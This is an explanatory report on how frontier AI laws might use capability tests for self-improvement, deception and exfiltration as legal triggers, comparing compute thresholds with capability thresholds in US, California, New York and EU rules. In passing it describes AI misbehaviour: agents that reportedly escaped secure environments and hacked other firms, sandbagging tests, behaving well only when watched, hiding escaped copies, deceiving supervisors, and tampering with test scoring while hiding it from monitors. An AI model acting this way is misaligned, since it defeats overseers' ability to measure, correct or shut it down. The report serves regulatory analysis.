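# Tests for self-improvement, deception and exfiltration as legal triggers for frontier AI rules

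## Legal triggers, capability tests and the three abilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Several governments now impose special duties on the companies that develop such models, and any such law must define which models it covers. Most legislators have chosen to define them by computing power, covering a model if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. An alternative is to test what a model can do and apply stricter duties once it shows certain dangerous abilities.

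Proposals for such tests often focus on self-improvement (a model's ability to advance AI research by itself), deception (misleading the people who oversee it) and exfiltration (copying itself out of its developer's control). All three bear on human control, which is people's ability to notice that a model is doing something wrong and to correct it or switch it off. Experts disagree widely about how likely a serious loss of control is. Some call it implausible and others think it likely enough to matter, according to an account of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The dispute has become less abstract since the summer of 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet that summer from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies.

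### How a trigger works in law

A trigger is a condition in a rule that, when met, brings a legal duty or power into effect. The threshold is the level of a measured quantity, or the described ability, that is enough to meet the condition.

Chemical safety law has used triggers for decades. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III, applies to industrial sites that hold dangerous substances and sorts the sites into two tiers by the weight they hold. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25, according to the annex as reproduced by the Polish labour-protection institute CIOP. A site with 9 tonnes of chlorine and nothing else dangerous falls outside the directive. At 10 tonnes, the operator must tell the authorities what it holds, how much and in what form, and must write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents.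 At 25 tonnes, it must also submit an emergency plan and a safety report that sets out the possible accidents and the measures against them. The authorities examine the report and can prohibit the site from operating.

The tonnage measures hazard, which the directive defines separately from risk. Hazard is an intrinsic property with a potential for damage, while risk is the likelihood of a specific effect in a given period or in given circumstances. A plant with 25 tonnes of chlorine therefore has the same duties whether it is run well or badly, and nobody has to predict an accident before those duties begin.

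Much of the remaining text covers cases that a simple quantity threshold would handle badly. An operator with 6 tonnes of chlorine (lower-tier limit 10 tonnes) and 10 tonnes of bromine (limit 20 tonnes) is under both limits, but must add the two fractions. Here 6/10 + 10/20 = 1.1, and a total of 1 or more puts the site in the lower tier. Substances that could foreseeably form when a process runs out of control count as present. Operators must report a significant increase in quantity in advance. If the European Commission finds that a listed substance cannot in practice cause a major accident, it can propose removing the substance from the list.

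A law on AI could follow this pattern, with a described ability replacing the tonnage as the trigger, and reports, safeguards or a halt to release as the duties. A model's ability is harder to measure than a quantity of chlorine, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out, and possibly on how the model behaves when it is under test.

### Thresholds on inputs, capabilities and risk

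Lawmakers can base a legal trigger for AI rules on what goes into a model, what the model can do, or the harm it is likely to cause.

Input thresholds measure the resources used to develop a model. The most common is a compute threshold, often set at 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of training. A threshold can also be set in money, such as the cost of a training run. Developers know these figures early, often before training starts, and outsiders can check them against records. A capability threshold describes something the model can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives the example of providing clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

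Risk thresholds limit the probability and severity of harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

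Koessler and colleagues argue that training compute is a very rough proxy for risk, and that capabilities are a better one, though still imperfect. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and capability as the main trigger for further safety measures. Risk thresholds would be used to help set the capability thresholds. A regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable. Analysts would then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities to the harm, and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit.

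The weakest part of this procedure is estimating the risk. Aviation regulators have long accident records, but nobody has comparable records for AI systems that escaped their developers' control. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company that has to stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They also say that capability thresholds can be stricter than necessary, because the companies that set them seem mostly to ask whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is. When they wrote, in June 2024, three developers had published capability thresholds and regulators had not yet used any.

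The Frontier Model Forum reached much the same ranking eight months later. Its brief is weak independent support, because it cites Koessler and colleagues and the Forum represents companies that such thresholds would bind. The brief does show that leading developers accept capability as a workable basis for their own safety rules, but not that they would accept it as a basis for law.

### Self-improvement, deception and exfiltration

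Self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Researchers call it recursive when each generation speeds up work on the next. One measure of its effect is an acceleration factor, the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a chosen earlier period. A factor of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did then. Self-improvement threatens control over AI partly because legislatures, safety tests and courts do not speed up along with the research. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a call by a group of civil-society organisations for limits on recursive self-improvement, rests mainly on this argument. Control may also suffer because people understand less of a model that other models designed. Much of this self-improvement could happen in internal use, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before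 or without public release.

Developers also want self-improvement, because it could speed up both product development and safety research. Many companies are already trying to automate their research, so a trigger on self-improvement would affect ordinary business. A trigger on deception would not, because no company sets out to build a model that misleads its own staff.

Deception here means behaviour by a model that causes its developers or overseers to believe something false about it or its actions, whether or not the model intends this. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also defines deception by its effects. In its formal definition, a signal is deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits or could benefit the sender. This separates deception from hallucination, in which a model produces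 nonsense or unfaithful content and gains nothing by it. For a statute, a test of effects is more practical than a test of intent, but it still depends partly on the model's inner workings, because someone has to establish what the model took to be true and what counts as a benefit to it.

Overseers act on what they believe about a model, so a false belief can undermine every later safeguard. Tests are vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is not deceptive in itself, but it would allow a model to behave well only when someone is watching.

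Exfiltration here means a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. In self-replication, the model also sets up working copies of itself on other computers. A developer can shut down, retrain or restrict only the copies that it controls. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published, developers committed to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control". This commitment includes operations during training and internal use, but not copies that have escaped.

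These abilities are more dangerous together than separately. A model that sandbags on a research test, or conceals a copy it has made, does not set off the legal trigger even as the danger grows. If a copy escapes, the developer can study the original to learn how the copy is likely to behave and what hardware it needs. But if the copy can improve itself, that knowledge goes out of date, and its successors may run on less hardware or be harder to find. This scenario is limited by the many chips needed to train a frontier model, which an escaped copy would have to rent or steal without being noticed. Self-improvement is easier inside the company, where the chips already are. A model that deceived the people supervising its research could therefore escape its developer's control while still running on the company's computers.

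### Capability, propensity and the two errors

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers give it a task and help it do its best. This help, called elicitation, consists of prompting, tools, extra training and computing time. Propensity is what a model tends to do without being told to. If a model copies its weights to another computer when instructed, it has the capability, but whether it would ever do so unasked is a question of propensity.

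Capability resembles hazard in the chemical directive, and propensity is closer to risk. Chen and colleagues trace deceptive behaviour to a combination of incentives left by training, the capability to perceive, plan and act, and circumstances that set it off, such as a gap in supervision. A capability evaluation covers only the second of these. That may be enough to justify precautions for self-improvement and exfiltration, just as the presence of 25 tonnes of chlorine is enough under the directive. It works badly for deception, because almost any fluent language model can write a convincing falsehood when a user asks for one. A trigger based on capability alone would therefore cover nearly every model and give a regulator very little information. A trigger based on the propensity to deceive would be far more informative, but testers would have to observe the behaviour in a model that may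 know it is being tested.

Any legal trigger can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. The Frontier Model Forum describes both errors for compute thresholds, which may exclude small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large benign ones. Capability thresholds replace these errors with others. Testers miss a dangerous model when they elicit its capabilities poorly or when it sandbags (deliberately underperforms), and they raise a false alarm when a model passes an artificial test but could not do the same thing in the real world.

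Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Regulators who fear misses can build in a safety margin by setting the trigger below the level of capability thought dangerous. The case for a margin is good here, since a false alarm causes expense and delay, while an escaped model may be impossible to recall. But if dangerous models are rare, most alarms may be false even when the test is fairly accurate. Suppose that one of the 20 frontier models produced in a year is dangerous. If testers flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, they will raise on average 0.9 true alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be mistaken. The legal consequences of an alarm should depend on this error rate. It is tolerable if each alarm leads to a closer examination, but a law that bans a product after each alarm will soon lose support.

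### How the three came to be grouped

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, did much to group these abilities together. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell initiated the first dialogue in October 2023. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories to the statement from the Beijing meeting, including Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

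IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. Under the first, an AI must not be capable of self-copying or self-improvement unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance", and the same goes for creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Read literally, the rule requires both approval and assistance, so a model that built its successor with the company's permission but without human help would cross the line. The last red line forbids any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four.

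The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds". This was an early call for a capability trigger, though they named no levels. They put the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice later that year, asked developers to show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

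Governments took up part of the list a little over ten weeks later. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries included the United States but not China. One paragraph of the statement covers chemical and biological weapons, and the next covers a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through circumvention of safeguards, manipulation, deception, and autonomous replication and adaptation without human permission. The ministers did not mention self-improvement. "Adaptation" is the closest term, but adjusting to new surroundings is much narrower than doing research on better models. The ministers did add propensity, which the Beijing line on replication and improvement omits because it covers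 only what a system is "able to" do.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented Seoul as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers themselves said only that they planned to identify thresholds and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. More than two years later, governments were still asking for common thresholds. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders and ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission asked United Nations members in September to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the capabilities, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. That November, nine governments and nine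 companies signed the Paris text, which includes a promise of a common evaluation framework for risks from growing autonomy, misalignment and loss of control, but no threshold.

Self-improvement, the ability missing from the Seoul text, has since become the most prominent of the three. In a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes this to a series of incidents and new warnings from AI researchers. Later that month, AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories objected that companies set, measure and judge their own limits on self-improvement. They urged governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders can verify.

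## How laws in force decide which models they cover

A capability can appear in four places in a law on AI: the scope, where it helps determine whom the law binds; a classification that puts stricter duties on some of the models within that scope; a duty, such as an obligation to test for a certain ability; and the definition of an incident that a developer must report. The effect of a test result depends on where the capability appears. If self-replication were part of a law's scope, a positive result could bring a new developer under the law. If it appears only in a duty, the result affects only what the developer must do next, because the law already binds the developer on some other ground, nearly always computing power, sometimes combined with money.

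### Two American precursors

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), included deception in its central definition. Under the order, a "dual-use foundation model" was a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to perform well at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks. Two were forms of misuse: help with weapons of mass destruction and powerful automated cyberattacks. The third was the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

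A model still met this definition if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre explained why in a 2023 commentary from the think tank CNAS: anyone with access to a trained model can often remove its safeguards with a few hundred dollars' worth of further training. The definition therefore depended on what a model could do after some effort by someone else, which is close to what testers now call elicited capability.

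The order did not specify how to measure any of this. It left the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for the reporting duties. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Although deception was part of the definition, training compute determined who had to report. The reports did cover capabilities, since companies had to give the government the results of their adversarial tests, including any on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

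California's legislators tried to make coverage depend partly on measured capability. Senate Bill 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as those models on common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. This second test would have covered efficient models trained with less computing, but it made coverage hard to predict. Before training, a developer would have had to guess how its model would score, which benchmarks counted and how close the scores had to be to those of the leading models.

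The legislators dropped the benchmark route during 2024 and settled on thresholds of both 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Critics had attacked its "heavy-handed mandates", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large, expensive ones the bill covered. The benchmark route might have answered part of that objection.

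### Classification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act formally uses capability to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties, and treats compute only as evidence of capability. All providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market, have basic duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model presents "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

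According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools that include benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the leading models improve, and a model can fall below it without becoming any safer.

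Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. It does not specify a benchmark or score. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance with a common rule of thumb: training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the 10^26 that American legislators have used.

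Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. For compute, the two weeks can start before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

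The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow the provider to base this rebuttal on the model's capabilities, so a capability test can release a model from the stricter duties (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The provider bears the burden of proof, but it also gains from a low score. A model that underperforms, whether through weak elicitation or sandbagging, therefore helps its provider's case. Showing that the model cannot copy itself would not be enough, because systemic risk also includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and other large-scale harms.

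The Commission may designate models below 10^25 operations as members of the class, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high impact capabilities of Article 51, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the list. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and training compute. The next are the kinds of input and output that the model handles, and benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's adaptability to new tasks, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and its access to tools. The last criteria concern reach, and the Commission presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000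 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

Autonomy is the criterion closest to the three abilities. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission states that a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether it is designated. A model that completes long tasks without help may well be better at copying itself or doing research, but autonomy is only a rough indication of either, and the criteria do not include deception. Designation also suits some dangerous models badly. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. A small model that was very good at escaping from computer systems but unremarkable in most other respects would not easily fit that description.

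The Commission can change much of this without a new law, through delegated acts that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can use them to amend the compute threshold, supplement the benchmarks and indicators, and update Annex XIII. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives two examples of such changes, a different compute figure and additional thresholds. The Commission could therefore probably add a criterion such as self-replication to Annex XIII. Making that ability sufficient by itself would be harder, because Article 51 still requires equivalence with the most advanced models.

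The Digital Omnibus on AI, the revision of the Act that the Parliament and Council adopted in May 2026, did not change this classification. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or built into medical devices. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 51 or 52, and the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission's AI Office began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These rules include a requirement that providers of the most advanced models address the loss of human control.

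### What European benchmarks for capability might look like

The European Commission has funded research on how to measure high-impact capabilities directly. In October 2025, it presented six studies by outside experts on subjects including compute, capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks and reach (European Commission, 2025). The studies represent the experts' own views and do not bind the Commission.

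Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining several benchmarks into a single score. Their basket consists of tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, plus a subset of MLE-Bench, a benchmark for machine-learning engineering. They take the weights from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. In simplified form, a model has high impact capabilities if

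w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T,

where s₁ to sₙ are its benchmark scores, w₁ to wₙ the weights, and T a threshold based on the performance of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked through an example with four benchmarks and more than 30 models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference but left the real choice to the enforcement authority. To save effort, evaluators could drop any model that did badly on individual benchmarks. The benchmarks, threshold and procedure would need an update every six months.

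This method would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that the quality of training data can greatly affect capability and does not show up in a count of operations. But the method would reveal little about the three abilities. MLE-Bench is relevant to self-improvement, while no benchmark in the basket tests for deception or exfiltration. This is partly by design, since one suggested selection criterion is that a benchmark should measure general capability, not particular failure modes or propensities. The choice of reference model also greatly affects which models are covered. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and a threshold at its level would now include many models far from the frontier.

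Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a general capability score is not enough to classify a model, because a model with middling scores can still have a dangerous tendency and a very capable one need not be dangerous. The paper proposes a "dual-trigger" framework, in which regulators consider both general capability and results on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful outputs or behaviour. This would bring propensity into the classification, but it would rely on safety benchmarks that have weaknesses. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but notes that many are very narrow and that many contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Fixed benchmarks may also miss unforeseen harms, so Vanschoren would add tests by human experts and monitoring after release.

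### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Self-improvement, deception and exfiltration appear most explicitly in the rules for models that the EU AI Act has already classified. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turns this into guidance that providers can follow. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code to help providers comply with the Act.

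Providers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four kinds of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The third draft, as Vanschoren summarises it, described loss of control as the inability to oversee and control autonomous models. The final text refers more specifically to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists self-replication, self-improvement and deception among the possible causes. When identifying risks, signatories must consider a model's capabilities, including evading human oversight and automating AI research.

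The final Code also contains a kind of capability threshold. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, and it may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above what the model has already reached. The signatory uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable and what safeguards the model needs. A test for self-replication can therefore have consequences under European rules, but only once the model is in the class, and the signatory proposes the tier and runs most of the tests.

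The Code also has less legal weight than a standard would. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised European standards give companies a presumption that they comply with the Act. As of that month, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### Frontier developers and incidents under SB 53

Newsom signed California's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It was the first state law specifically on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also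 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties. None of these definitions depends on a model's capabilities. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for looking only at the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same compute figure.

The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. It makes some sense alongside a compute test because few companies without large revenues or rich investors can afford 10^26 operations. Still, a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would escape the heavier duties.

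Those heavier duties take capability into account. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. Each company chooses its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and its framework must explain how it defines and assesses them. Such a risk can arise, for example, when a model evades its developer's or user's control. The framework must also cover internal use, including the chance that a model gets round the company's oversight.

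The definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services, explicitly mentions deception. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the first three kinds of incident, all of which involve harm that has already happened: unauthorised access to, or exfiltration of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model that copied its weights to a rented server without hurting anyone would not fall under the exfiltration clause.

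The clause on deception applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, whether or not this causes injury. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in the words of a California Assembly committee analysis.

The second limit makes sense because researchers who study deception create situations that tempt or instruct a model to deceive. If each resulting deception counted as an incident, the companies that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports, and others would have a reason to test less.

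But the same limit prevents the clause from working as a test-based trigger. A developer does not have to report the result of a deception test as an incident under this clause, however alarming it is. The clause is about propensity and depends on someone catching the model in ordinary use, which is hard because successful deception goes unreported. Legislators who wanted test results to count would have to write a separate provision. Under that provision, a result could lead to closer examination, so that a company would not have to treat its own research as an accident.

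The wording also leaves some cases unclear, because it excludes only tests designed to elicit deception. For example, a model taking a programming test might tamper with the scoring and then hide this from the company's monitors. Read literally, the exclusion would not apply, and the developer would have to report the behaviour if it demonstrated the required increase in risk. However, the developer designs the tests and is usually the only one who knows their purpose. A narrow reading of the exclusion would be more useful to the state, because deception that nobody was looking for resembles deception outside a test.

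### New York's RAISE Act and a classified federal threshold

The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a different design. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation, if they cost more than $5 million to train. Its list of safety incidents included the escape of model weights, even if no one was injured, provided there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

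Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The agreed version applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. These duties are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, capability thresholds enter the law through the developers' frameworks and don't determine which models it covers.

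The federal government took the opposite approach in June 2026, but only for cyberattacks and on a voluntary basis. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

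This threshold for scope is based on capability, with no compute figure, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Secrecy has a purpose, because a published cyber benchmark would help developers train for the test and might show attackers what to aim for. But companies cannot plan for a secret threshold, and the scheme avoids this difficulty mainly because it is voluntary and imposes no duty on anyone. The Congressional Research Service warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

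The table sets these texts side by side.

| Text | Status | What decides coverage | Where a capability appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | In the interim, 10^26 operations | Definition (deception); reporting duty (self-replication) |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in the final version | Scope, in the first version only (benchmarks) |
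| EU AI Act | In force | High impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Classification (general capability); duties (loss of control) |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Duties (company thresholds); incidents (deception) |
| RAISE Act | Due to apply from January 2027 | Compute, and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Duties (company thresholds) |
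| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Classified cyber benchmarks | Scope (cyber capability) |

### Why legislators chose compute

Developers have to reserve and pay for chips before training starts, so a compute threshold can bind a company during training and internal use, when no finished model exists to test. A capability threshold applies later. The AI Act says in a recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only after its release. The Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes its compute figure as an initial threshold.

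Compute is also easy to count and hard to dispute. An inspector can check a company's figure against its chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use, and two accountants who count a model's training operations should arrive at almost the same number. By contrast, teams that test the same model for self-replication may disagree because one had better tools or more time. A consistent measure matters when a law carries penalties, since a company should be able to know whether the law applies to it.

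Even a compute threshold needs rules about what to count. California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A recital to the EU AI Act covers all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic training data. These rules can determine whether a model crosses the threshold, but disputes over them are about accounting, and courts and regulators know how to settle those.

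The main objection to compute thresholds is that better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in about 3.3 years, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. A dangerous ability that first appears in a few covered models would later appear in models the law does not cover.

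Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold for algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but these can call for opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch every model with that ability. Better hardware makes 10^25 operations cheaper, so more ordinary models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. The AI Act favours the second aim because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A trigger for self-replication would need the first, because the ability to escape is no less dangerous when many models have it.

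None of the training thresholds count the computing power a model uses after training. Many models now improve their answers by working through a problem at length, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Two users of the same model can therefore get different levels of capability from it, depending on how much computing power they use on each task. A law could count the computing power used at run time, but the developer would not know the figure in advance and might not control it.

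Distillation weakens the link further. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can acquire much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. European rules cover part of this. The recital counts the generation of synthetic data, but does not mention the training of the larger model that produced it. Under the Commission's guidelines, according to Technology's Legal Edge, smaller variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose models. But that status carries only the basic duties, which include no tests for loss of control. The distillation clause in New York's original bill addressed the problem more directly, although it would not have covered any copy that cost $5 million or less.

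These objections are strong against using compute as the only trigger. They are weaker as long as dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, because the law then covers the first model with a new ability and regulators have some time before smaller models catch up. How much time depends on how fast algorithms improve and how freely companies or thieves can copy the leading models.

### Compute as a filter for testing

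Defenders of compute thresholds often reply that compute should only identify models for closer scrutiny, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). In such a two-stage design, developers register any training run above a compute threshold. This threshold can be fairly low, because exceeding it leads only to tests and a few basic duties, such as protecting the model's weights. Evaluators then test the model, and the law imposes stricter duties if the model reaches a capability threshold.

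Regulators can also test models in stages. Vanschoren recommends expensive safety evaluations only for models that exceed a set level of general capability or that will be used in high-risk fields. A regulator might start with a few cheap benchmarks, exclude the models that clearly score low, and reserve slower elicitation for the rest. This works if general capability is a good predictor of the dangerous ability. It probably is for self-improvement, because automated research needs a wide range of skills, but it is less reliable for deception, which has causes other than skill.

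Tests can find a dangerous model only if the filter selects it. Suppose developers train 100 general-purpose models in a year, 3 of which have a dangerous ability, and a compute filter selects 20 models, including 2 of the dangerous ones. If testers detect 90% of the dangerous models they examine, they will find 1.8 on average, or 60% of the 3. Even a perfect test would find only two thirds. If the regulator lowers the compute threshold so that the filter selects 50 models, including all 3 dangerous ones, testers will find 90% of them on average. However, they will have to evaluate 30 more models, and if they wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, false alarms will rise from 1.8 to 4.7.

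A low filter will not catch every distilled or unusually efficient model, so the design also needs a way to cover those it misses. One option is a power similar to European designation, under which a regulator could order tests of a small model after a warning from scientists, an incident, or evidence that the developer had copied a more capable model. Unlike designation under the AI Act, this power should not require the model to match the general capabilities of frontier models.

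Existing laws already come close to the two-stage design. In Europe, a model enters the stricter class based on compute, and providers that follow the Code then compare its capabilities with tiers they have defined themselves. In California, the law selects developers by compute and revenue, and they then apply the thresholds in their own frameworks. Neither system has a second threshold set by a public authority. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore set different thresholds and owe different safeguards. Either company can also change its threshold as its models approach it, provided it follows the rules on documenting the change.

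Regulators could keep using compute at the first stage and add a common threshold at the second. They would then need tests reliable enough to serve as legal triggers, starting with tests of a model's ability to do AI research, the ability companies are already trying hardest to build.

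## Testing whether a model can do AI research

AI researchers spend part of their time on engineering, such as writing code, running training jobs and making both faster. They spend the rest judging which ideas are worth trying and what the results mean. Testers can often score the engineering automatically, because they can measure whether a program runs faster. Judgement is much harder to score, and models have been worse at it than at engineering on most tests so far.

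### One task from start to finish

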